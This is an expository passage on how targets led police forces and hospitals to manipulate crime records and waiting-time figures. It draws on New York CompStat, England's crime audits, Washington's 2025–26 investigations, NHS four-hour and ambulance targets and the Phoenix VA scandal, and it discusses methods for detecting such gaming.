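In 2008, John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired captains and more senior officers. More than 100 said that pressure to reduce crime had led to unethical changes in crime reports. Some described colleagues searching online for cheap versions of stolen goods. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, one of the city's seven major crimes, and a valuation of $1,000 or less makes it a lesser offence. Others described commanders going to crime scenes to talk victims out of complaining.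 In Eterno and Silverman's 2012 survey of nearly 2,000 retired officers, about half of the most recent retirees said they personally knew of manipulation.

These surveys are good evidence that the practice existed and that many officers knew about it. They can't measure how often it happened, because an officer who knows of three altered reports in a career and one who saw them every week may both answer yes, and several officers may be remembering the same case.

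The department commissioned an outside review after a whistleblower's disclosures. The committee, led by the former prosecutors David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, reported in 2013. It found from the department's own audits that misclassified reports tended to understate crime and could appreciably affect some published rates. It also found that the audits were poorly suited to catching complaints that had never become reports.

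Crime in New York nevertheless fell substantially. The city had more than 2,200 murders in 1990 and fewer than 350 in 2013. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, compared the police figures with health department records of killings and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that these independent sources showed similar declines. Downgraded thefts may have exaggerated the improvement in some years, but they can't explain a decline of that size. Crime also fell in cities that did not use CompStat, so the decline alone doesn't show how much of it the system caused.

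### England counts the missing crimes

England and Wales had a better check on police figures than New York did. Since the early 1980s a large household survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, has asked people about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. Police officers don't handle the answers, and their commanders' careers don't depend on the results. This makes the survey an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal with few or no consequences attached.

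In the years after 2006, police-recorded crime fell roughly twice as fast as the survey's estimate for comparable offences. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes both, suspected that forces were following the recording rules less carefully. A serving officer gave Parliament similar evidence. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, its mark of quality, from the police figures.

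HM Inspectorate of Constabulary then examined more than 10,000 reports from the public across all 43 forces for *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, published in November 2014. Inspectors used the original calls and logs to judge whether each report should have led to a crime record. The police had failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes that people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The failure rate was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Forces had also wrongly cancelled records of crimes, including rapes.

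Some officers told the inspectors that pressure to perform had distorted their recording decisions. But the inspectors also blamed heavy workloads, poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. The 19 per cent includes both strategic behaviour and neglect, because a missing record doesn't show whether an officer hid the crime or neglected to record it.

The inspectorate put recording accuracy at about 92 per cent in inspections that began in 2021. Going from 81 to 92 per cent would by itself raise recorded crime by almost 14 per cent. Recorded violence rose sharply after 2014, but the household survey showed no comparable increase, and statisticians attributed much of the rise to better recording. Judging the police by their own figures would therefore have penalised them for improving their recording.

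The survey has gaps too. It misses murders, because the victims can't be interviewed, it excludes businesses, and it reaches too few victims of rare crimes to give precise yearly figures. It is also much less useful for a single city. If 2 per cent of people suffer a certain crime each year, a poll of 600 residents will find about a dozen victims, and chance alone could easily make that eight or sixteen. Washington has no yearly victim survey large enough to settle the argument about its crime figures, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

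### Washington's investigations

In May 2025 Washington's Metropolitan Police Department suspended Michael Pulliam, commander of its 3rd District, over questionable changes to crime data. He denied wrongdoing. On 11 August President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, took temporary control of the department and sent in the National Guard. City officials said violent crime had fallen by 35 per cent in 2024, but Trump called the figures fake.

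Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for the District and a Trump appointee, opened an investigation. In December, she announced that her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses, and concluded that a "significant number" of the reports were misclassified, making crime look lower than it was (Newsday, 2025). She brought no charges. A draft of the findings described both honest errors and deliberate downgrading, according to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*.

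Pirro also argued that Trump must have reduced crime by more than people thought, since the earlier figures were too low. That follows only if the police stopped misclassifying crimes when the federal operation began. If they kept misclassifying them at the same rate, the percentage fall would be unchanged.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed the seven serving district commanders and one suspended commander, and kept them all anonymous. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by the majority's staff, says that the police chief, Pamela Smith, put so much pressure on commanders that they lowered the published crime figures by whatever means they could. Some commanders said that she humiliated them at daily briefings when crime rose, and that they had seen colleagues lose their posts after bad news.

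According to one witness, Commander A reported an assault with a dangerous weapon after a shooting in which nobody was hit. A superior called back to say it sounded like endangerment with a firearm, a category the department does not publish. Commander A asked whether this was a question or an order, and learned that a more senior officer had already decided.

The House Oversight Democrats drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same eight interviews. In *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), they quoted commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade crimes, and others who called the daily figures accurate. Commander D thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have been classified as unlawful discharge, an even lesser offence. The Democrats also cited a leaked draft of the prosecutors' memorandum, which listed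 only six wrongly classified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. The draft also listed ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon.

Both parties chose quotations from transcripts that the majority had not released. The mayor, Muriel Bowser, complained that two officials had supplied 20 of the majority's 22 long quotations criticising Smith's management, and that the committee had not interviewed Smith or any assistant chief. The Democrats' selection has the same weakness. Some of the testimony is compatible, though. Commander B told the committee that the department's leaders wanted the lowest possible figure to report at the end of the year, and also that hiding crimes would be foolish, because the chief would then move officers out of the district. A commander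 can have both incentives, and which is stronger probably depends on how likely the commander is to lose the job over a bad briefing.

### Names, numbers and missing controls

The department's own investigation produced the most specific evidence, a 554-page report that linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pulliam reclassified 157 offences and said he did so to make the records accurate. Captain George Donigian downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", a category the daily figures leave out. He admitted labelling crimes as less serious than they were, and blamed extreme pressure and mistreatment at crime briefings.

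Donigian's admission is much stronger evidence than Pulliam's total, because a commander can have good reasons to reclassify an offence. Investigators also quoted a lieutenant who said that everyone knew the 7th District was "cooking the books". That remark alone would be only one officer's opinion, but the investigators also found that the district often misclassified serious crimes such as burglary.

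Smith did not speak to the investigators, and she has consistently denied manipulating the figures. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, the investigators concluded that her treatment of subordinates had badly damaged the department but did not find that she had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She may not have needed to, because a captain who has watched a colleague lose a post over a rise in thefts can work out that classifying crimes differently could help him keep his own.

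The department moved to dismiss 13 officials and put them on leave in May 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that by late July, 11 were still on leave and two had left the department. The disciplinary cases were still going on, so the accusations against most of these officials remain unproven.

In July the city's inspector general published an inquiry that Bowser had requested into whether the department had adequate safeguards between 2015 and 2025. It did not assess whether individual reports or the published figures were accurate, so its finding of a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" describes how easily errors could get through but not how many did.

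The department had lost its most important safeguard in 2013, when it closed its Staff Review Unit. The unit's examiners worked outside the patrol command, compared each offence with the officer's written account and could send reports back. The department never replaced the unit. Authorised users of the records system could change the offence on an approved report without getting a second approval or telling the reporting officer. The system logged these changes, but no unit routinely read the logs.

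The software also made carelessness easy because it let officers submit incomplete reports. Inspectors sampled 107 reports that supervisors had rejected and found that 66 had blank or inadequate accounts or lacked other required information. When a report has no account of the incident, a later reviewer cannot use it to check the recorded offence.

In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under one number, believing that they concerned the same event. The dispatcher queried this, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries close together. Nobody accused the supervisor of manipulation, but two of the burglaries would have gone unrecorded if the dispatcher had not happened to ask.

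The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and began setting up a new office to audit reports. But it declined to compare emergency calls with the reports that followed, arguing that operators are not trained in criminal law and that their first descriptions often differ from what officers find. The inspector general agreed that such differences are normal, but asked the department to reconsider because the comparison could reveal incidents that never became reports. The English experience supports the inspector general. An auditor who reads only existing reports can find a downgraded assault, but inspectors found the 19 per cent that English forces had failed to record because they started from the original calls.

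### How far crime fell in Washington

The department's count of violent crimes fell from 5,336 in 2023 to 3,467 in 2024 and 2,473 in 2025, according to figures Marimon compiled from its website in *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends*. For the entire 2024 fall to be false, the police would have had to hide nearly 1,900 more violent crimes than in 2023. If all 157 of Pulliam's reclassified offences were violent crimes that he wrongly removed in 2024, restoring them would reduce that year's fall from 35 per cent to 32. Donigian's 360 cases were thefts, so they would not affect this total.

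Other reports may also have been altered. If the share of violent crimes that stayed in a published category had dropped from 95 to 85 per cent, a recorded fall of 35 per cent would mean a true fall of about 27 per cent. The recorded figures would then seriously overstate the improvement, though it would still be large.

Homicide counts are the best check on the direction of the trend. A killing usually leaves a body, a death certificate and a family asking questions, so a captain can't easily record it as something else. "The more serious the crime, the more reliable the data," the criminologist Thomas Abt told MPR News (2025). Washington's homicides fell by 32 per cent in 2024 and were down by another 31 per cent in mid-December 2025. Hospital figures cited by Bowser showed 33 per cent fewer firearm injuries in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The police do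 not compile those figures, which include many non-fatal shootings.

Homicide counts can't verify the figures for theft or for assaults without guns, which may follow different trends. They are also small, so they fluctuate a lot. The department recorded 31 homicides by late March 2025 and 11 by the same date in 2026, a fall of 65 per cent that is unlikely to last all year.

Jeff Asher, whose firm collects crime data from police departments, thought D.C.'s murder figures were very reliable but had doubts about the rest. He told FactCheck.org, for *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), that the police department's public website probably overstated the decline in crime, but he saw no similar problem in the data the department sent to the FBI. Robberies had fallen fairly evenly across the city's districts, so he doubted that one commander could be responsible for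 the drop. An even fall could reflect a real decline or a recording habit shared by the whole department.

The FBI's data can help because the FBI classifies offences by its own definitions. An assault that moves from a published D.C. category to an unpublished one may still count as an aggravated assault for the FBI. The FBI's count of violent offences in the city fell by only about a tenth in 2024, compared with 35 per cent for the police total. The police total excludes aggravated and felony assaults, as the Daily Caller News Foundation complained, so the most quoted figure for Washington's success covered only part of the city's violence. Because of that exclusion, the gap between the two figures does not measure cheating.

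The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, in Washington and in other American cities that supplied data.

| Offence | Change in Washington | Average change in the cities studied |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | −41% | −18% |
| Carjacking | −63% | −47% |
| Robbery | −20% | −17% |
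| Larceny | −18% | −6% |
| Gun assault | +13% | −6% |
| Aggravated assault | +45% | −2% |

Washington's fall in homicide fits a national pattern, which makes it more believable but harder to credit to the city's police or to Trump. The rise in aggravated assault fits neither the national pattern nor the trend in the city's other offences.

Gun assaults are a subset of aggravated assaults, so we can subtract them from the council's figures to get the rate for assaults without guns. That rate nearly doubled, from about 25 to 47 per 100,000 residents, as we would expect if supervisors under investigation had stopped downgrading assaults. A shooting is harder to downgrade than a blow from a bottle or a shove with a knife in hand, so a change in classification should show up mostly in assaults without guns, as the increase did.

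The department introduced new classification training in February and March, but its *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) already showed assaults with a dangerous weapon up by 39 per cent on 24 March. Training can hardly have caused all of that increase, though officers may have become more careful once the investigations began. The number of assaults committed may also have risen. By mid-August the increase was 40 per cent, and Axios (2026) reported that it was unclear how much of it came from changes in classification. The department added that a significant percentage of domestic violence cases count as assaults with a dangerous weapon.

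If reclassification explains most of the rise, the 2025 figure was much too low and the 2026 figure is more accurate. Even so, the 2026 rate of aggravated assault is 21 per cent below the rate for the first half of 2019. Auditors could test the explanation by taking a random sample of emergency calls from 2024, 2025 and 2026, removing the dates, and having the same independent examiners classify every incident.

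## Hospital waiting-time targets that changed both care and records

English hospitals and ambulance services also keep the records on which the government judges them. They belong to the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), which is free to patients and where long waits had been a problem for decades. In 2000 the government announced a series of maximum waits for England. From 2001 it rated NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances, from zero to three stars each year, based partly on a few key targets. Managers of poorly performing trusts could lose their jobs, while managers of successful ones gained more freedom and could keep some surpluses. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning.

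### Three clocks

Each target depended on a clock, and staff had some control over when it started and stopped.

| Service | Clock starts | Clock stops | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department (A&E) | The patient arrives | The hospital admits, discharges or transfers the patient | 98 per cent within four hours from December 2004, 95 per cent from November 2010 |
| Ambulance, life-threatening calls | The service takes the call, at a moment that trusts defined differently | The crew arrives | 75 per cent within eight minutes |
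| Planned treatment | A specialist decides to admit the patient | The patient enters hospital | Nobody over 18 months by March 2001, tightening to six months by December 2005 |

The government first wanted every A&E patient to leave within four hours, but accepted 98 per cent because a few patients need longer for medical reasons. Hospitals later faced fines. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011–12, a hospital where fewer than 95 per cent of patients left within four hours in any week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer, roughly twice what it earned from an average A&E visit.

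The ambulance target dated from 1996 but became a key target for star ratings only in 2002–03. Patients who needed planned treatment had a separate limit on their wait for a first specialist appointment. After that appointment, the waiting time in the table excluded any period when the hospital suspended them from the list because they were too ill for surgery or couldn't come on the date it offered.

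### What waiting does to patients

A shorter wait can make a patient healthier, whereas a higher test score can't make a child a better reader. People with strokes, heart attacks or septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. For someone who needs a new hip, a long wait means months of pain, which is part of the harm the NHS wants to prevent. In these cases, a hospital that cuts waits does some good even if its only aim is to protect its rating.

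For someone with a sprained wrist, a fifth hour in A&E is mostly a sign of poor organisation, such as too few doctors or no free beds on the wards. Those shortages can also harm patients directly, so crowded hospitals could have more deaths even if the waiting itself were harmless. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reported on a study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. This kind of comparison can't fully separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the crowding that caused it.

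The effect also depends on which part of the visit gets shorter. Two hours in the waiting room add as much to the recorded time as two hours under observation for a suspected heart attack. Getting the patient to a doctor sooner should help, but cutting the observation short could be dangerous.

### How trusts shortened the times

The most useful response was to treat patients faster. A&E departments installed computer systems that alerted doctors as a patient neared the deadline, and most employed people to monitor every patient's time. NEJM Clinician summarised interviews with 27 leaders at nine hospitals, where the share of patients leaving within four hours ranged from 76 to 95 per cent before the target and from 86 to 99 per cent after it. Staff made these changes because of the target, and the times fell because patients moved through the department sooner, as the government wanted.

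Some hospitals worked to shorten waits only while the government was measuring them. Bevan and Hood cite surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, in which doctors widely reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for that period. The recorded times could all be accurate and still misrepresent waits during the rest of the year. This was an adversarial failure, and it harmed the patients whose operations were cancelled.

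Admission to a ward also stops the A&E clock. A doctor who can't decide whether a patient should go home can admit her after three hours and fifty minutes. Many hospitals opened medical assessment units, where urgent patients can stay for up to 48 hours. *Performing or not performing*, a paper on the four-hour target, points out that moving a patient to such a unit may "stop the clock" without improving care much. The patient gets better treatment sooner if the unit has the right specialist, but if she only waits in a different room, the hospital has met the target without improving her health. If the doctor knows this when he moves her, the failure is both causal and adversarial.

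A related target required hospitals to get emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours of deciding to admit them. Some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. This altered only the record, because the patient was still lying in a hallway.

Other hospitals delayed the start of the clock by keeping patients in ambulances outside until A&E staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This reduced the recorded wait even though patients waited just as long or longer. The practice may also have harmed people who never appeared in the hospital's figures, because ambulances waiting outside couldn't respond to other emergencies. The NHS later changed the rule so that the clock starts no more than 15 minutes after an ambulance arrives.

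A manager could admit planned-treatment patients closest to the time limit before those with more urgent conditions. Every recorded wait would be accurate, but the hospital would be treating patients in the wrong order. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, mention a court case involving an allegation that senior managers had put long-waiting "routine" patients ahead of patients whom doctors had marked "soon".

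One major hospital similarly met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments that no target covered. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. This reallocation shows why the average wait is a poor guide to harm, since a short delay for a patient with a progressive eye disease can matter more than a long one for somebody with a minor complaint.

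### Corrected and invented times

Ambulance services produced the clearest signs of false records. Normally, the number of calls falls gradually with each additional minute of response time. Bevan and Hood illustrate a pattern with a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls just after it. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

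Trusts could also change which calls counted. The share of calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, far more than differences in local health could plausibly explain. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people in time. This would have improved care for people in towns at the expense of rural patients.

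Reported performance rose sharply after the star ratings were introduced. Before them, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. In Wales, which had no star ratings, the figure was about 50 per cent, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The comparison suggests that the ratings had an effect, but without reliable response times we can't tell how much of the difference came from ambulances arriving sooner.

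National auditors found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff had made some of the changes by following incorrect procedures, but other changes looked deliberate. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood concluded from such investigations that between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target, depending on the study. The true share could be higher or lower, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood suspected that the government preferred not to check them.

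A national survey of patients provided a check on the official figures. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96 per cent of A&E patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may have misremembered, or counted time in an ambulance or assessment unit that the hospital left out. The survey figure was up from 69 per cent two years earlier, which also suggests a real improvement, from a much lower level than the official one.

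Locker and Mason found in 2005 that A&E departures also peaked at the four-hour limit, though less sharply than in the ambulance data. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* described a large national spike in 2007–08, but also some trusts that had none because they dealt with most patients well before the deadline.

A spike could mean that doctors hurried, that they admitted patients early or that somebody changed the times. Locker and Mason later suggested examining the last digit of each recorded time. If nobody alters the times, each digit should appear about equally often. Gruber and colleagues applied this test to data from 2011 to 2013 and judged that staff had probably miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. Someone who carefully varied the invented times could escape the test. But almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in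 2011–12, which would be odd if they could easily have changed a few more records.

Deaths are harder to explain as hurried care, because their timing doesn't depend on the target. CHKS (2016), a company that sells data analysis to hospitals, counted more than 300 deaths in A&E recorded in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. Staff may have hurried to close the record or move the body, but some of the recorded times were probably wrong.

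### England and Scotland

Planned treatment is a better test of the whole system because Scotland, which shared a health policy with England until 1999, did not adopt England's targets. Scotland then kept a 12-month guarantee with some exceptions, but didn't publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers in the same way.

Propper and colleagues compared how waiting times changed in England and Scotland after 2000, much as Dee and Jacob compared groups of American states. We can split their estimates, in days, as follows.

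| Patients' waits | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 75th percentile | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| 90th percentile | +48 | −7 | −55 |
| Average | +12 | −1 | −13 |

These changes allow for a trend common to both countries. The 90th percentile is the wait that only a tenth of patients exceed, and most of the 55-day effect there comes from Scottish waits getting longer. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have grown without targets. This is plausible, since Wales and Northern Ireland had trends similar to Scotland's, but it does not mean that England cut its longest waits by 55 days. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same researchers, found that the size of the effect also differed between published and unpublished data, although England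 did better in both.

English hospitals did not achieve this by treating fewer people. Planned admissions rose by about 11 per cent relative to Scotland, with no detectable fall in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The waiting-list targets didn't cover heart attacks, so something else may explain that fall, but it gives no sign that hospitals were neglecting emergencies.

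Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit within three months unless it treated them. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th. It also suspended about 70 more patients and removed about 180 more from its list.

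Some of those suspensions and removals may have been justified, since lists contain people who have moved away or no longer want surgery. Propper and colleagues found no link between pressure and death rates and concluded that the practice was probably harmless. However, their measures covered only treated patients. If a hospital wrongly removed someone from its list, that person might never have been admitted, and any harm to them would be missing from the data.

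They found no convincing evidence that hospitals changed the order in which they admitted patients. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks did fall in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the targets. Waits also did not cluster just below the limit.

Later figures show a different pattern under a newer standard, which limits the whole wait from referral to treatment to 18 weeks. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) described an analysis which found that hospitals concentrated on patients approaching 18 weeks and did less for those who had passed it. The older limit fell every year, so a patient kept waiting just under 12 months would soon exceed the nine-month limit that replaced it. The 18-week limit has stayed the same, so hospitals have more to gain from treating patients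 just before they reach it.

### The search for harm in A&E

Many doctors expected the four-hour target to do more damage because it put pressure on decisions about very sick people. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for such damage in all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence that hospitals had neglected unmeasured work or gamed the target in the ways critics had suggested.

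A smaller study of 15 departments over the same years found no change in admissions, deaths in A&E or return visits within a week, Becker's Hospital Review reported. But the share of patients leaving in the last 20 minutes before the deadline rose from 4.7 to 8.4 per cent, and among elderly patients from 7.4 to 17.3 per cent. Elderly patients often have several illnesses and take longer to diagnose, so a rushed decision could harm them most.

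However, an inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust found that an excessive focus on time targets had caused a significant increase in deaths and a major outbreak of infection, according to *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia*. Both findings can be true, because an average over 155 trusts can improve while one trust goes badly wrong. Investigators also chose Mid Staffordshire because people were already worried about it.

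### How the four-hour target affected deaths

Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no systematic records from before the target and no exempt English hospitals for comparison, so they used the spike in waiting times at four hours to estimate what would have happened without the target. This extended the bunching method that researchers applied to New York's exam scores.

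The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval, excluding the intervals between 180 and 400 minutes. They chose the lower limit by eye, where the pattern began to change. They set the upper limit so that the number of extra patients before four hours equalled the number missing afterwards.

By this estimate the target shortened the average visit by 7 minutes. Visits in the affected range became 21 minutes shorter, and patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes earlier on average.

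Estimating the effect on admissions and deaths is harder, because the target changed who was in the group leaving before four hours. Patients with long visits tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward would raise the group's admission and death rates even if doctors treated everyone exactly as before. Gruber and colleagues calculated the rate to expect from this mixing alone:

expected rate = p × (rate for patients who would have left before four hours anyway) + (1 − p) × (rate for patients whom the target moved forward)

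Here p is the share of patients who would have left before four hours even without the target. Suppose p is 80 per cent, and doctors would have admitted 35 per cent of those patients and 50 per cent of the others. The expected admission rate without the target is then 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 50, or 38 per cent. If the actual rate is 43 per cent, the target has caused the other 5 points.

The target raised the share of patients admitted by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients received little further treatment, so many of the admissions were probably made just to end the recorded wait. These admissions still cost the government money, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent. Doctors also ordered about 5 per cent more tests.

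Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent. Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasted one year and led to no further costs. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), gives the same 14 per cent reduction in 30-day deaths.

The target distorted medical decisions but probably also saved lives. To find out why deaths fell, Gruber and colleagues divided patients into 36 groups by diagnosis. Deaths fell most in the groups whose visits shortened most. These were generally the patients with the most serious illnesses, and the target had not raised their admissions more than other patients'. When the wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same reduction in deaths. Both patterns suggest that shorter visits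 saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

The causes of death fit this explanation. About 70 per cent of the reduction was in deaths from diseases of the heart and circulation, lungs and digestive system, where prompt treatment often matters. Cancer deaths, which an hour in A&E is unlikely to affect, did not change. Nearly half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner. Nearly half came from shortening treatment in A&E, after which seriously ill patients could go to a specialist.

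The method's main weakness is its assumption about which patients doctors hurried. If doctors hurried the stable patients and kept the most unstable ones past four hours, those who stayed longer would be unusually likely to die. The method would then overestimate how many of the hurried patients would have died without the target, and therefore how many lives the target saved.

Gruber and colleagues checked this by applying their method to characteristics that no doctor in A&E can change. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of selection, and patients whom the target moved forward had slightly worse medical histories than the others, the opposite of what this objection requires. Doctors also rarely had much choice, because a typical department had only three or four patients near the deadline at any moment. These are good checks, but the recorded characteristics explained only 6 per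 cent of the variation in deaths, and a doctor at the bedside can see signs of deterioration that aren't in the database.

The method also assumes that doctors didn't slow down care for patients who left within three hours in order to speed it up for those near the limit. Several tests supported this assumption. Because the method holds staffing and computer systems constant, it estimates the short-run effect of the deadline itself, in hospitals that had already reorganised around it.

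The study is therefore fairly strong evidence against critics' view that hurrying doctors was killing A&E patients. It provides much less evidence about patients outside the department, such as those waiting for an ambulance stuck in a queue or those whose operations the hospital cancelled to free beds.

### Secret lists in Phoenix

In 2014 a scandal at a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, showed how false waiting records can also harm care. The department, which treats US military veterans, wanted new patients to have an appointment within 14 days, and managers' performance reviews and bonuses depended partly on meeting that target.

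The recorded wait began on the date the patient wanted to be seen. Staff could look up the next free appointment, offer it to the veteran, and enter that date as the one he wanted, so a veteran who had waited three months would have a recorded wait of zero days. Staff also left many veterans off the official electronic waiting list and kept their names on printouts and other unofficial lists.

The department's inspector general examined 226 veterans' first primary-care appointments. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, but the true average was 115. In May 2014 investigators found about 1,700 veterans waiting for appointments who were not on the official list. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned that month.

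A retired doctor had alleged that as many as 40 veterans died while waiting for care. The inspector general found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not say conclusively that the delays caused the deaths. Many people on a long waiting list are old or ill, so some will die whatever the hospital does.

If an English ambulance crew arrived after 8 minutes and 40 seconds and someone later changed the record to 7 minutes 55, the change did not affect how quickly the crew had reached the patient. In Phoenix, staff also used the record to know whom to call, so altering it changed veterans' care. A veteran who was missing from the official list could lose his place or never get an appointment.

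### England's targets in 2026

English A&E departments have not met the 95 per cent standard nationally since July 2015. In 2019 a review for NHS England, the body that runs the service, proposed replacing the standard with measures that included the average wait. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) argued for keeping the target because waits far beyond four hours lead to noticeably more deaths. NHS England kept it but set lower interim goals. Its planning guidance of October 2025, when the figure was about 74 per cent, asked hospitals to reach 82 per cent by March 2027.

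The ambulance service dropped its eight-minute target in 2017. It now aims for an average of seven minutes for the most urgent calls and 18 minutes for the next category, which includes most strokes and heart attacks. Under an average target, a crew that arrives in 8 minutes 10 seconds gains hardly anything by claiming 7 minutes 59 seconds, though falsely "correcting" a time by a large amount would still improve the figure.

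For planned treatment, the official standard is that 92 per cent of people on the list should have waited less than 18 weeks. In October 2025 about 62 per cent had. The government wants to reach 70 per cent by March 2027 and 92 per cent by March 2029.

Hospitals can move towards this goal by treating more people or by *validation*, which means checking whether everyone on the list still needs and wants treatment. They look for duplicate entries and for patients who have died or had treatment elsewhere, and send messages asking people whether they want to stay on the list. The size of the list changes like this:

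change in the list = people who join − people treated − people removed for other reasons

If 100 people join a waiting list while the hospital treats 90 and removes another 20 through validation, the list shrinks by 10 even though the hospital has treated fewer people than joined. If all 20 removals are correct, the new figure is more accurate, but the fall is not due to faster treatment. If five of the 20 still need surgery and were removed because they missed a text message, the hospital has also lost track of them.

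In 2025 NHS England paid hospitals extra to validate their waiting lists, which gave them another reason to remove names. A payment for each removal is the same whether or not the patient still needs treatment. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals had already removed more people under pressure from the earlier targets.

Trolleys in hallways have also returned on a large scale, and are now called corridor care. The four-hour clock keeps running for a patient in an A&E corridor, but it can stop if staff admit her to a ward and put her in a corridor there. In January 2025 the Royal College of Nursing published a survey of more than 5,000 nursing staff across the UK. About two thirds said they cared for patients in unsuitable places every day, and many said patients had no oxygen supply or call bell within reach. Nurses who had seen the problem were probably more likely to answer, so the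 survey can't show how many patients it affects.

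## Telling the mechanisms apart with data

We can use the patient survey, the last digits of the recorded times and the trend in Scotland each to answer a different question about England's hospital waiting times. To find out why a number improved, we need a comparison that rules out some explanations, and we need to know which it can't rule out.

The table lists seven comparisons, using schools as the example. "Removes" shows what can no longer affect the result, and "leaves" shows what is still mixed together in it.

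| Comparison | Holds fixed | Removes | Leaves | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded retest | The pupils and the kind of test | Altered answers | Learning, reallocation and coaching | Pupils try equally hard both times |
| Audit measure | The pupils and the subject | Gains specific to the official test | Learning, and coaching that helps on both tests | Both tests represent the same goal, and nobody prepares pupils for the audit |
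| Gains by item | The pupils and the day of the test | Anything that raises all questions equally | Reallocation, coaching, and topics that are easier to teach | All question types would otherwise have improved equally |
| Bunching at a cut-off | The exam and its pupils | Smooth differences in ability | Altered scores, and effort aimed at the cut-off | Without the cut-off, the counts would be smooth |
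| Persistence in later years | The pupils | Gains that exist only in one year's records | Learning, and coaching that still works next year | Next year's records are honest, and learning does not fade quickly |
| Long-run outcomes | The pupils, followed into adult life | Gains of no use outside the test | Learning, and the value of the certificate itself | The groups would otherwise have done equally well |
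| Places or dates without the target | The measure | Trends that affect both groups | The target's whole effect on the measure, real and false | Both groups would otherwise have changed alike |

An inflated test score can improve a pupil's long-run outcomes even if the pupil learned nothing useful, so those outcomes are an imperfect check on learning. In New York, inflated scores helped some pupils pass and graduate, and a diploma can raise earnings by itself.

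Most of these comparisons have equivalents outside schools. For example, inspectors who classify the original calls to the police do something close to a guarded retest, because they check the police record against the event.

### A retest and an audit together

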